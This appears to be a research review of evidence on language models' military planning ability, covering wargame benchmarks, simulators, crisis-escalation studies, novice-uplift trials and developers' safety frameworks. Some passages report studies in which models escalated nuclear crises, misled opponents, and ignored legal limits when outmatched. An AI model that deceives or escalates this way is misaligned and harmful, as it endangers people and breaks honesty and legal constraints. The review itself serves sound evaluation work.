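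The researchers also rated the reasoning more broadly. The officers were better at reading terrain, while the models sometimes missed small features that an experienced officer considered critical and made minor factual errors. The researchers rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet "outstanding" at tracing how one event leads to others, and the officers "moderate". This rating may reflect the length of the answers as much as the quality of judgement, because a model can write out a long chain of consequences and a five-person debate in seconds, while an officer has reason to keep the answer short. The paper describes blinding only for the marking of facts, so these broader ratings may not have been blinded.

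### Trouble with terrain and maps

Other work also found weakness with terrain. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), a study listed by Dakota State University, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues adapted a commercial platform from the software company Palantir to develop courses of action for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. They fine-tuned a model on manuals and other military documents and tested it on scenarios that senior military professionals wrote.

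The tool showed promise on some scenarios, but it misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and, most importantly, could not work properly with graphics. Battalion plans depend heavily on maps that show where each unit goes. The model had been trained on manuals, so ignorance of doctrine probably did not cause these failures. The study's abstract gives no scores and does not identify the graders or mention blinding, so its list of errors is more informative than its claim of promise.

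Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, chose not to use language models to develop courses of action during an exercise in Louisiana. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, he explains that the models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". His staff did use them for mission analysis and writing orders, and he thought they could help test courses of action that people had developed. Officers of the division writing for the Modern War Institute also think people should develop courses of action, because the work depends on imagination, a feel for terrain and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. These are informed opinions, but the brigade did not compare models with human planners at this task.

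Added software can make up for some of this weakness. According to Ohlund, the DASH-3 tools accounted for fuel, timing and routes across the map. A language model does not need to estimate distances well if it can use a routing program to calculate travel times. But the resulting plan would be poor evidence of what the model had learned from text.

### A British evaluation of planning aids

An earlier project for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory aimed to find useful ideas rather than score plans. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a 2024 symposium on command and control research, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues describe two planning aids that both used a language model with retrieval from a small collection of documents.

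One aid listed the people and organisations with an interest in an issue and described how each might see it. It ran on Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023, and took 10 to 15 minutes to answer. The other proposed decisive conditions, the changes a campaign must bring about to reach its goal.

Two former military planners used the aids to plan the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. Both belonged to the research team, had led an earlier planning week on the same invasion, and had produced some of the material that the aids searched. Their colleagues observed them and questioned them afterwards. There was no blind grading and no comparison group without the aids. Some of the software did not work yet, so members of the team imitated it.

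The planners found that the first planning aid named interested parties they had not thought of. They had more doubts about the decisive conditions. Some were too deductive: they followed from the campaign's goal without adding an idea about how to reach it. For the port evacuation, such an aid might propose "all 600 people have left", which only repeats the mission. A more useful condition would be that people reach the pier as fast as the ships can carry them away. Other conditions were too tactical for operational-level planning.

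Turner and colleagues trace both faults mainly to the documents. The aid had too little material on the weak points a plan could exploit, so it worked from a description of the goal. Some of its sources were also about tactics. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by rerunning the aid with better documents.

The paper concludes that planners and software did better together than either would have done alone. The study had no comparison group, so this is an impression, and the researchers rate their own evidence as low. They also argue that usefulness matters more than accuracy at this level, because complex problems have no correct answer and even a doubtful suggestion can start a good discussion. This is a fair way to judge an aid for generating ideas, but not a finished plan, which can contain definite errors such as putting 120 passengers on a ship with 100 seats.

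### Separating the model from its data and software

In all these studies, the language model, if there was one, had help.

| Study | What had learned from text | What people supplied | Added software or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-3, best tool | Unknown | About 20 pages, which the company had reformatted | A planning tool built for the experiment |
| Ten disguised battles | Three general-purpose models | Each side's forces, weaknesses and strategy | A fixed series of questions |
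| Battalion planning | A model fine-tuned on military documents | Scenarios by senior professionals | Palantir's platform |
| UK planning aids | Falcon 40B in one aid, an unnamed model in the other | Documents on Sicily and the planners' earlier work | Retrieval, and people imitating unfinished software |

The disguised battles come closest to testing a language model alone. They suggest that training on text is enough for a model to write a competent analysis of a situation that someone has already organised. The DASH results are stronger on speed and validity, but much of that may be due to the people who prepared the data and chose which constraints to check.

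An experiment could separate these contributions by changing one part at a time. The organisers could give the operators the same reformatted data as the tool, run an ordinary language model on the original 20 pages, and run the tool with its language model removed, if it has one. If the reformatted data raised the operators' score from 48% to 80%, data preparation would explain most of the gap between them and the tool. If the tool still scored 97% without a language model, text training would have contributed nothing to its validity score.

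## Plans played out in simulators and against opponents

A simulator carries out a plan, while a human grader has to imagine how it would go. The program moves each ship or unit as the plan directs, applies rules for what happens next, and records the result, which good layout and confident prose do not improve.

In the port evacuation, suppose the first ship never fails, but the second has a 10% chance of breaking down for good before each sailing. The first ship can carry four of the six loads alone, so the evacuation works if the second ship completes at least two sailings. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A simulator that ran the plan 1,000 times would report about 190 failures, revealing a risk that the timetable doesn't show. But the plan's score also depends on the designer's guess about breakdowns. If the designer had put the chance at 1%, the same plan would succeed 98% of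 the time.

A plan can also win by exploiting the rules of a game, which does not show that the planner knows how to fight. In 1981, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed the fleet that won a national tournament of a science-fiction wargame. The fleet relied on large numbers of slow, heavily armed ships that experienced players had not thought worth building. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again the next year with a fleet well suited to the new ones.

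Making a wargame's rules more realistic takes more people and machines. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes Global 21, a US Naval War College game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Its new simulation tools helped determine only which side had found and tracked some of the ships, yet they required extra computers, specialists, staff and floor space. Researchers who test language models mostly use much simpler simulators.

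### COA-GPT in a modified video game

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested a planning assistant that they built at the US Army Research Laboratory. It works in five steps.

1. The prompt tells a language model that it assists a commander, and adds a few lines of doctrine naming the forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks.
2. The user supplies the mission (cross a river, destroy the enemy force and take an objective), the positions of the bridges, and a list with the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. Some versions also receive a map image.
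3. The model, a version of GPT-4, returns a named course of action with a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit. A command either sends a unit to a point, fighting whatever it meets, or sends it against a particular enemy unit.
4. A person looks at the plan on a map and comments in ordinary language, and the model revises it.
5. The commands run in StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game that Army researchers had modified so that its units stand in for tanks, infantry and aircraft.

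Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two comments to keep the comparison fair. The first was to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation units. The second was to assign the scout to one bridge and split the remaining ground units into two groups with separate targets. The second comment contains much of a plan, so the scores after feedback partly reflect the planning of the person who wrote it.

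The score added 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% lower on average than a human expert. The text-only version without any feedback scored higher on average than several programs trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, including one trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

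The comparison with the trained programs is the most informative about learning from text. Three short statements of doctrine cannot explain the result, so most of the knowledge the model used must have come from its training. It also produced a plan in seconds on a map it had never practised on. But the problem left out much of what makes planning hard. The model knew where every enemy unit was. Enemy ground units took up fixed defensive positions and fired at whatever came within range, and enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic enemy as future work.

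The expert had a higher average score than COA-GPT, lost the fewest units and destroyed the most, although the abstract claims that COA-GPT showed "superiority". COA-GPT lost more units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may be because its units followed a single command throughout, while the expert kept steering them with a mouse and keyboard. If so, some of the expert's lead came from better control rather than a better plan.

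The scoring rules also hide some of the losses. A unit that crosses a bridge and is then destroyed scores zero, the same as a unit that never moved. The published list of rewards includes none for taking the objective, which was the purpose of the mission. Each version produced five plans and ran each one ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs amount to little more than five independent tests.

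DVIDS reports that the Army has since included COA-GPT in Project Convergence Capstone 6, a very large experimental field exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders can now show what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap the system's components, so the scores from 2024 may be a poor guide to how the current version performs. The announcement says that COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it gives no figures for the quality of the plans. The laboratory still describes the system as experimental.

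### What IFPV's gains are measured against

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Zhengzhou University in China, relies more on software around the model. One language-model agent proposes routes, a second estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third turns the routes into a timed sequence of actions. A rule-based checker then sends back any plan that breaks a constraint.

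The plan runs in a two-dimensional simulator in which aircraft attack a defended command centre, and each engagement lasts at most 20 simulated seconds. The attackers must follow their plan unchanged, so they cannot make up for a bad plan by improvising. The defenders can adapt, and a small language model, Qwen3-8B, makes their decisions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on records from the same simulator to predict where the attackers would go.

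According to the abstract, IFPV raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7%. Both figures come from the first two rows of this table, and neither involves the adaptive defender.

| Measure | Defender | Compared with | Comparison | IFPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeeded | Simple | One model planning in a single step | 72% | 86% |
| Aircraft lost per mission | Simple | One model planning in a single step | 2.28 | 1.33 |
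| Missions that succeeded | Adaptive | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 61% |
| Aircraft lost per mission | Adaptive | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The rise from 72% to 86% is 14 percentage points, a relative increase of 19.4%. "Cost" here means the average number of aircraft lost, although the paper elsewhere defines it as a mix of losses and ammunition. The comparison is with a stripped-down version of the same system, and the simple defender is called "No_Brain".

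The rows with the adaptive defender are a harder test. IFPV's success rate was still about 12 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but it lost slightly more aircraft, so the large saving in aircraft disappears when IFPV is compared with a strong general-purpose model. Oddly, IFPV lost fewer aircraft to the adaptive defender than to the simple one. The two experiments probably used different settings, so the drop from 86% to 61% is not a clean measure of the effect of an adaptive opponent.

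Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the agent that proposes routes, success against the simple defender fell to 65%, below the 72% of the single-step version. The model seems to have needed the most help with finding routes, which fits the trouble with terrain and maps in earlier studies.

### Reading a plan and running it

The same paper makes a rare direct comparison between judging plans by reading them and testing them in a simulator. A language model and human experts each ranked seven of IFPV's plans from the text, and the plans were then ranked by their results in the simulator.

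| Plan | Language model | Human experts | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reading cannot replace simulation, citing Plan 2, which the model ranked fourth although the plan failed with severe losses. But the experts' ranking differs from the simulator's only in the order of the top two plans. The model misplaced four of the seven plans but correctly identified the best and worst. These results do not suggest that experts who read a plan carefully are easily misled, though seven plans provide only weak evidence.

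It is also unclear how far to trust the simulator's ranking, which put Plan 7 last. Another table in the paper gives success rates for seven plans with the same labels, possibly the same plans, and Plan 7 has the highest rate against the adaptive defender, at 73%.

### When the opponent is a language model

An opponent that reacts is not always harder to beat. In six comparisons, Huang and colleagues replaced the simple defender with GLM-5, a general-purpose language model. GLM-5 let more attacks through than the simple defender in five of them and the same share in the sixth. Some of those averages appear to rest on only three runs, so the size of the gap means little. But a model that adapts to a wrong reading of the situation can do worse than a fixed routine. An earlier version of the trained defender, which weighted all units equally when predicting movements, let one plan succeed in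 90% of runs, compared with 62% for a defender that made no predictions.

The fine-tuned defender did better, though the paper's claim about it is hard to check. According to the abstract, it stopped 31.8% more plans than a rule-based defender, but the tables give different figures. Averaged over four planners and two levels of difficulty, the share of failed missions rose from 66% to 72%, a relative increase of about 8%. For the seven labelled plans, the share rose from 29% to 40%, or about 39%.

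### Benchmarks built on wargames

The most useful comparison with people comes from a Chinese study, *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It drew questions from more than 400,000 recorded games on MiaoSuan, a wargaming platform where people and programs compete. About 150 people, from novices to national-level players and military instructors, also answered the questions. In the part on choosing what to do next, participants saw a map of the game with its units and recent moves, and had to pick or write a course of action. These are the scores out of 100.

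| Participant | Score |
|---|---|
| Elite players and instructors | 92.3 |
| Experienced players | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 51.1 |
| Novices | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 30.0 |

Three of the four models beat people with basic knowledge and little practice, but all four lost clearly to experienced players. Yin and colleagues report that the gap was largest in games that required changing strategy partway through, where the best models reached only 45% of expert performance. Accuracy also fell as sequences got longer, from 60–70% over 50 to 100 steps to 35–40% over whole campaigns.

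A model graded the answers, partly on clarity and completeness. That should have favored the language models, so the experts' lead is probably real. But some of it may come from reading maps better rather than planning better. The questions relied on pictures of a map, and in a separate test of reading such pictures, the best model scored 58.2 and people scored 79.9. A model that misplaces the units will choose badly even if it plans well. All of these models are also well behind current ones.

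Answering questions about a game is different from playing it. Yin and colleagues also built an agent that uses a language model to play whole games. Its average win rates against two demonstration opponents ranged from 5% to 65%, depending on the scenario.

Newer models have mostly played each other. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), two models each try to destroy the other's base on a 13-by-7 grid, and neither can see beyond its own units and buildings. They can also send messages, propose a ceasefire or bluff. Ricci ran 54 matches among 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The map changes every time and the game's code is private, so no model could have memorised a solution.

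In 85% of the matches, and 78% of those under the later versions of the rules, a model won by saving up for a nuclear launch. Ricci attributes this largely to the rules, under which both sides launch in secret and a side that launches alone wins outright. Victories with tanks were rare but came sooner, after about 12 turns on average instead of 19. This might mean that the models overlooked a better plan, or that tank attacks succeed only early in a match, since the average leaves out the attacks that failed.

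The illegal moves are more informative about planning. About 58% of them came from mistakes about the state of the game, such as giving orders to a unit that no longer existed. However, each turn began with a fresh copy of the model, which received the current board, the results of the previous turn and the messages so far, but no record of its own earlier plan. People remember their plans as they play, so this setup probably makes the models look more muddled than they would with a similar memory.

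Ricci rightly calls the ranking of models preliminary. Each model played 3 to 15 matches, against different opponents, and rarely replayed an opponent with sides switched. The prompt also contained two phrases of tactical advice, about scouting early and pushing tanks forward.

*Orak* (2025), a collection of video games for testing models, has an even smaller sample of strategic play. Seven models played StarCraft II against each other, with one game per pair, or 21 games in all. Its fighting game gave a more suggestive result. A small model, Minitron-8B, beat all the others head to head, although it had not led when models played against the game itself. Scores against a fixed opponent may therefore be a poor guide to scores against one that reacts.

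*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) addresses recall most directly, by testing models on a strategy game that nobody had played before. General ideas about strategy still help, but models could not have read a guide to the game. So far only small, cheap models have played it, on a fully visible board where combat does not involve chance. The paper leaves testing the strongest models to future work.

### Service members against a machine

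Few tests have pitted AI against people in a wargame. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI opponent in a NATO crisis game set in the Arctic, and notes that most attention has gone to AI as an aid to decisions. In October 2026, Marine Corps University announced a much larger trial, the Mindgame tournament, in which service members, defence civilians, contractors and allied personnel will play against an AI.

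MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* describes two scenarios, a battle between carrier groups and one with drone swarms. The players will use Command: Professional Edition, which Marine Corps University lists as a simulator of engagements from the end of the Second World War to the present and beyond. Play is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results have appeared.

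The Mindgame tournament between military service members and an AI will provide little evidence about language models, whoever wins. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) quotes the announcement, which describes the AI adversary as using "computational game-theory techniques". Strategy Robot, the company that built the adversary, was founded by Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist whose poker programs beat leading professionals by calculating strategies from the rules of the game. The only language model mentioned in the announcement is part of a separate tool that lets players discuss their finished games.

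A small version of the port problem shows how such a program can plan without learning from any text. Suppose the port has two gates and the planner has only enough staff for one. An umpire controls the crowd and sends everybody to one gate. If the staff are there, 100 people board in the first hour. If they are at the other gate, only 40 do. If the planner always staffs the east gate, the umpire will soon send the crowd to the west gate, and only 40 people will board. If the planner chooses by tossing a coin, 70 people board on average whatever the umpire does, and no method can guarantee a higher average. A game-theory program works out this kind of balance for far larger problems.

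Players may face the AI many times, and each player's result is the average of their five best games in each scenario. A determined player can therefore look for a weakness in the program and count only the games played after finding it. This scoring suits a contest, but the first few games would give a better comparison of planning ability.

### What crisis simulations measure

The studies that attract the most attention are about whether models escalate conflicts, not how well they plan. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues let language models run eight fictional nations and choose actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict.

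*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The overall responses were similar, but the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London repeated the exercise with three newer models, which played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Payne also describes models that misled their opponents and reasoned about what the other side believed.

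These studies measure what a model chooses, not how well it plans. In the port, one planner might put 120 people on a ship with 100 seats because it is the last sailing, while another keeps to the limit and leaves 20 behind. Neither choice shows who is the better planner. A more skilful planner would have found a timetable that avoided the problem. Similarly, an escalation score does not show whether a model that escalated had read its position well, or whether a calmer one was prudent or had missed an opportunity.

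Park and colleagues cite a simulation in which models played opposing national leaders as a sign that models can reason strategically across complex conflicts. Their claim has some support, because a model cannot deceive an opponent consistently without keeping track of what the opponent knows. But a model can produce sensible-sounding reasoning about an opponent and still lose. When a crisis game does have a winner, the win is limited evidence of skill, because the designer's rules determine how much a threat is worth, and a model that beats other models may lose to a diplomat.

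The later *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the design in which models play nations, measuring legal risk and harm to civilians as well as escalation. *WARBENCH* (2026), which scores the tactical decisions of nine models, suggests that models' choices and skill can affect each other. The models reasoned worse when their side was heavily outmatched, and they increasingly ignored legal limits as they tried to solve unwinnable situations. Models that seem to prefer breaking the rules may sometimes have failed to find a plan that follows them.

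## Whether a model makes an inexperienced planner more capable

Benchmarks and simulators score plans from a model or from software built around one. They do not measure uplift, which is researchers' term for how much better people do a task with a model than with only the other resources they have.

Concern about misuse depends more on uplift, meaning how much a model improves what its user can do, than on how well the model plans by itself. A government that wants to attack a neighbour already has a planning staff, and a model may only save that staff some time. A small armed group may have nobody trained to plan, so even a mediocre model could help it more than an excellent one would help the government. The same applies to the port evacuation, where a harbour master who has never seen a planning manual could gain more from a model than a headquarters with the same two ships, whose officers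 already know to ask about the second ship's engine.

A good model can still make little difference to what a novice can do. Suppose a model finds 80% of the faults in a set of plans. It adds little if novices with a search engine already find 75%, but it could add a lot if they find only 20%, as long as they understand its answers and notice when it is wrong.

### A trial that would measure uplift

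A trial of uplift in planning could work like this.

1. The organisers write an unpublished, non-violent planning problem, such as a port evacuation with a packet of a dozen documents. One document mentions that the second ship's engine is overdue for repair.
2. They recruit people with no planning experience and assign each one at random to use either a model and internet search, or internet search alone with its AI features blocked.
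3. Everybody gets the same packet, the same amount of time and the same short lesson on using language models.
4. Experienced planners grade the plans in a common template, without knowing which group wrote them.

The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be keener or more capable than those who don't. The comparison group should have internet search because most doctrine is public, and comparing against people with no resources would credit the model with information they could have found through a search engine.

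Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. Trained officers working without a model would show how far the novices still fall short of them, and the model working alone would show whether the novices improve its plans or make them worse.

The trial would also have to be fairly large. If 30% of the search group and 50% of the model group noticed the engine, the organisers would need about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 40% of the model group noticed it, they would need about 350 in each.

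No published trial of this kind appears to exist for military planning. Wilcox and Metcalf write in *AI Command and Staff* (2026) that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and exercises for several years, but that its true effect on human thinking and decisions is "unexplored".

### Soldiers with an AI search tool

The closest randomised military experiment is about intelligence analysis, which supplies some of the facts planners use. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had a tool that answered questions from the articles, summarised them and labelled names and places. The other 15 had the same screen with an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who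 took nearly four hours on average, supplied the reference answers.

The soldiers with the AI tool scored significantly higher overall and did better on 20 of the 21 questions. Their estimates of how likely various claims were to be true were also closer to the experts'. The gains were clearest on questions with short factual answers. The difference was not significant on three of the seven blocks of questions, where the answers needed more argument.

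Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as questions become more complex and ambiguous. That is plausible, but two of those three blocks came near the end, when both groups were running out of time. The experiment also had so few soldiers that it could easily have missed a moderate gain.

The tool also answered two trick questions wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed, though none had. A planner who asked such a tool which document confirms that the second ship is fit to sail might likewise get a passage about the ship's seating, presented as confirmation.

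The result applies only loosely to novice planners. The soldiers were mostly students on a master's course in intelligence and security, and they had to find and assess facts rather than decide what to do about them. The tool also did much less than a current chatbot can.

### What officers noticed when they used models

Two accounts come from officers who used language models for planning itself. Both are observational, and nobody assigned people at random or compared the plans with ones made without a model.

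Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which a few of the officer students had access to a language model. The students were more likely to use it when they worked outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer, for example, was much keener to consult it when he was assigned to be a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found the model's answers redundant.

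This pattern fits the idea that models help beginners more than experts, but the evidence comes from surveys and usage records, which measure demand for the tool, not the quality of the plans. An artillery officer is also less likely to spot a mistake about supply than one about artillery, so a model may seem most useful on the subjects its user is least able to check. Staffs were bigger in the last exercise, so students had more colleagues to ask, and Chapa and Cantu found that they often asked each other instead of the model. A harbour master with no staff can't do that, so a model might help more there than it did at the college.

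The model might also help less, because most of the students had little experience with such tools and struggled to get anything useful out of them. Those who kept using the model in later planning steps reported better answers, though this may be because they were more skilful users.

The second account is by Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at the headquarters of US Forces Japan. His team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and other models in its real campaign planning. Denzel (2026) writes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that AI "raised the floor" by making it much quicker and easier to produce and revise a coherent plan. But it did not resolve conflicts between the headquarters' duties to keep forces ready, manage an alliance and carry out policy. Each framework the models produced was tidy and easy to defend but broke down somewhere, usually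 because it put one duty above another.

Denzel's team made use of these failures. The planners generated several frameworks, looked for where each broke down, and advised the commander to accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one. This required people who could see that a well-written framework was wrong. Denzel warns that even professional staffs have treated a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision, and a novice would probably be more inclined to do so. In the port, a model could write a balanced plan with the goals of keeping families together and sailing on time, but somebody would still have to decide whether a ship waits when half a family is missing.

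The brigade officers in Louisiana reported a gain that depended even more on having a staff. According to the Modern War Institute, they discussed their plan for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed them, and half an hour later an AI tool had drafted the brigade's order from the transcript. A person without a staff would have no such discussion to transcribe. Novices may also miss calculation errors. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) found that a system called Donovan lacked computational and geospatial reasoning. Someone who has never planned a movement has little sense of whether a travel time is realistic.

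### Novices in a biology laboratory

Military planning lacks a randomized trial of whether models help novices, but biology has one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 sessions over eight weeks.

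Much of the design would suit a trial of planning. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, gave all participants the same four-hour lesson in using language models before assigning them to groups, and blocked AI tools for the internet group. That group could read forums but not post questions, so nobody could get help from a live expert. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

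The main outcome was completing a sequence of three of the tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that they made success less likely, to 2.62.

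Models seemed to help people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group reached the step. A planning trial should also record partial progress, such as whether a novice listed the assumption about the second ship, tested it, and then changed the timetable. Otherwise the trial would miss the effect of a model that got people two-thirds of the way to a sound plan.

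The result may not transfer to planning. Models may help novices more with planning, because a model can write much of a plan, whereas the laboratory tasks needed manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Current models are also far stronger than those of mid-2025. But models may help less with planning because novices get less feedback. Participants could tell from a failed experiment that something was wrong, and they could try again as often as they liked. A novice planner gets no such signal until the plan is under way, when mistakes may be hard to correct.

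By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using models of about the same generation were 4.16 times as accurate on text-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

A low starting point can make a ratio look impressive, since a rise from 5% to 21% is also about fourfold. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests. Still, the contrast with the laboratory suggests that models help much more when the result is text. Planning is closer to the written tests in this respect, but those tests had answer keys, whereas a planning staff has to work out what the problem is.

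Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices were not using the models' full capabilities. A benchmark score for a model alone may therefore overstate what a novice can do with it.

Amazon's study has the closest design for judging written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked more than 500 non-specialists to write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Some had a model and some had only internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, and nobody carried them out. The experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to a specialist's in all four fields, but the study confirmed a substantial gain for users in only one. Amazon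 then added safeguards before release, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the study's thresholds. The study is good evidence that expert-level output doesn't necessarily make users much more capable, so output quality and user gains need to be measured separately.

A trial of military planning could copy this design, which separates help with writing plans from help with revising them. One group wrote its plans with the model from the beginning, while another wrote plans without it and revised them with it the next day. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may come from the extra time. Gupta and colleagues also summarise an earlier RAND study of attack planning, which found no significant difference between teams with and without a language model. That study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023, so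 it is weak evidence about current ones.

### Whether execution is the bottleneck

Even if a model greatly improves an inexperienced planner's written plans, this might change little in practice. Military methods have long been public, and most people who read about them do not become able to use them.

The political scientist Michael Kenney studied this problem among militants in Britain and Spain, in articles published in 2010. He used the Greek words techne, for technical knowledge that a manual can set out, and mētis, for the practical cunning that people gain by repeatedly doing something in changing conditions. Militants could find plenty of techne online, but those who relied on it made basic mistakes. Kenney concluded that a website was a poor substitute for practice and time with experienced people, which is a version of the argument from tacit knowledge.

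Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy, found a similar gap in national armies. *Military Power* (2004) describes a "modern system" of fighting that European armies had developed by 1918 to survive heavy firepower. It relies on cover, dispersal and cooperation between different kinds of unit. Armies have published these methods for about a century, yet many still cannot apply them. The methods take long training and need junior leaders who act on their own initiative, which some governments are afraid to allow. In *Nonstate Warfare* (2021), Biddle extended the argument to non-state armed groups, whose methods he explains largely by their internal politics and institutions.

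If Kenney and Biddle are right, such groups lack practice, discipline and trust, and a model supplies none of these. Suppose an organisation succeeds only if its plan is sound and its people can carry it out, and a model raises its chance of a sound plan from 30% to 60%. Its chance of success rises from 3% to 6% if its people can carry out a sound plan 10% of the time, and from 27% to 54% if they can do so 90% of the time. The model would therefore help most in an organisation that has capable people but no planners. The harbour master may be in this position, with experienced crews and nobody to write a timetable.

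Neither body of work shows how often planning is the weak point. Kenney wrote mainly about hands-on skills and secrecy, and researchers know more about incompetent militants than competent ones because the police catch more of them. The armies Biddle studied usually had staffs, so their failures are little evidence of how much a group without a staff would gain from something like one.

The main reply is that a model, unlike a manual, can answer questions and adapt its advice. The harbour master can describe the port to the model, ask what happens if the second ship fails at hour 6, and then ask how to shelter the people still waiting. Ryle argued that somebody has to see which page of a manual applies, and a model can at least suggest one.

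*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting in which officer students questioned a model called Hermes and used its answers to refine their courses of action. Scale AI had loaded the model with doctrine and academic work. The account is weak evidence about novices because the students were experienced officers who had training sessions on how to question the model, and because Tadross worked for Scale AI.

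The biology trial is a better test of the reply, because its participants could question the models for eight weeks. They got further through the steps than people without models but were no more likely to complete the main sequence, so conversation evidently did not replace practice for work done by hand. Between the second week and the last, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while the people without models became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

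The reply is stronger for planning, since much of that work consists of asking and answering questions. But a model can adapt only to what its user describes. If the harbour master doesn't mention that the second ship has been trailing black smoke all week, the advice won't allow for it unless the model asks about the engine. A trial could test whether such questions help by instructing one group's model to question the user before it offers a plan.

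### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the precautions each would require. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for conventional military planning.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has four thresholds. Two are about helping people produce chemical or biological weapons, and one is about AI systems that could sabotage important institutions. The fourth is about automating research in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power. Weapons development, one example given for this threshold, is the closest the thresholds come to military matters, but designing a weapon is different from planning an operation. For now, Anthropic tests this threshold only for research on AI.

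OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Another framework, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May to meet new legal requirements, lists cyber offence, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among its areas. The announcement does not mention conventional military planning. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the older framework in August, so its categories may change.

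OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cyber abilities and therefore needs stronger safeguards. A model could become much better at helping novices plan military operations without triggering a similar requirement.

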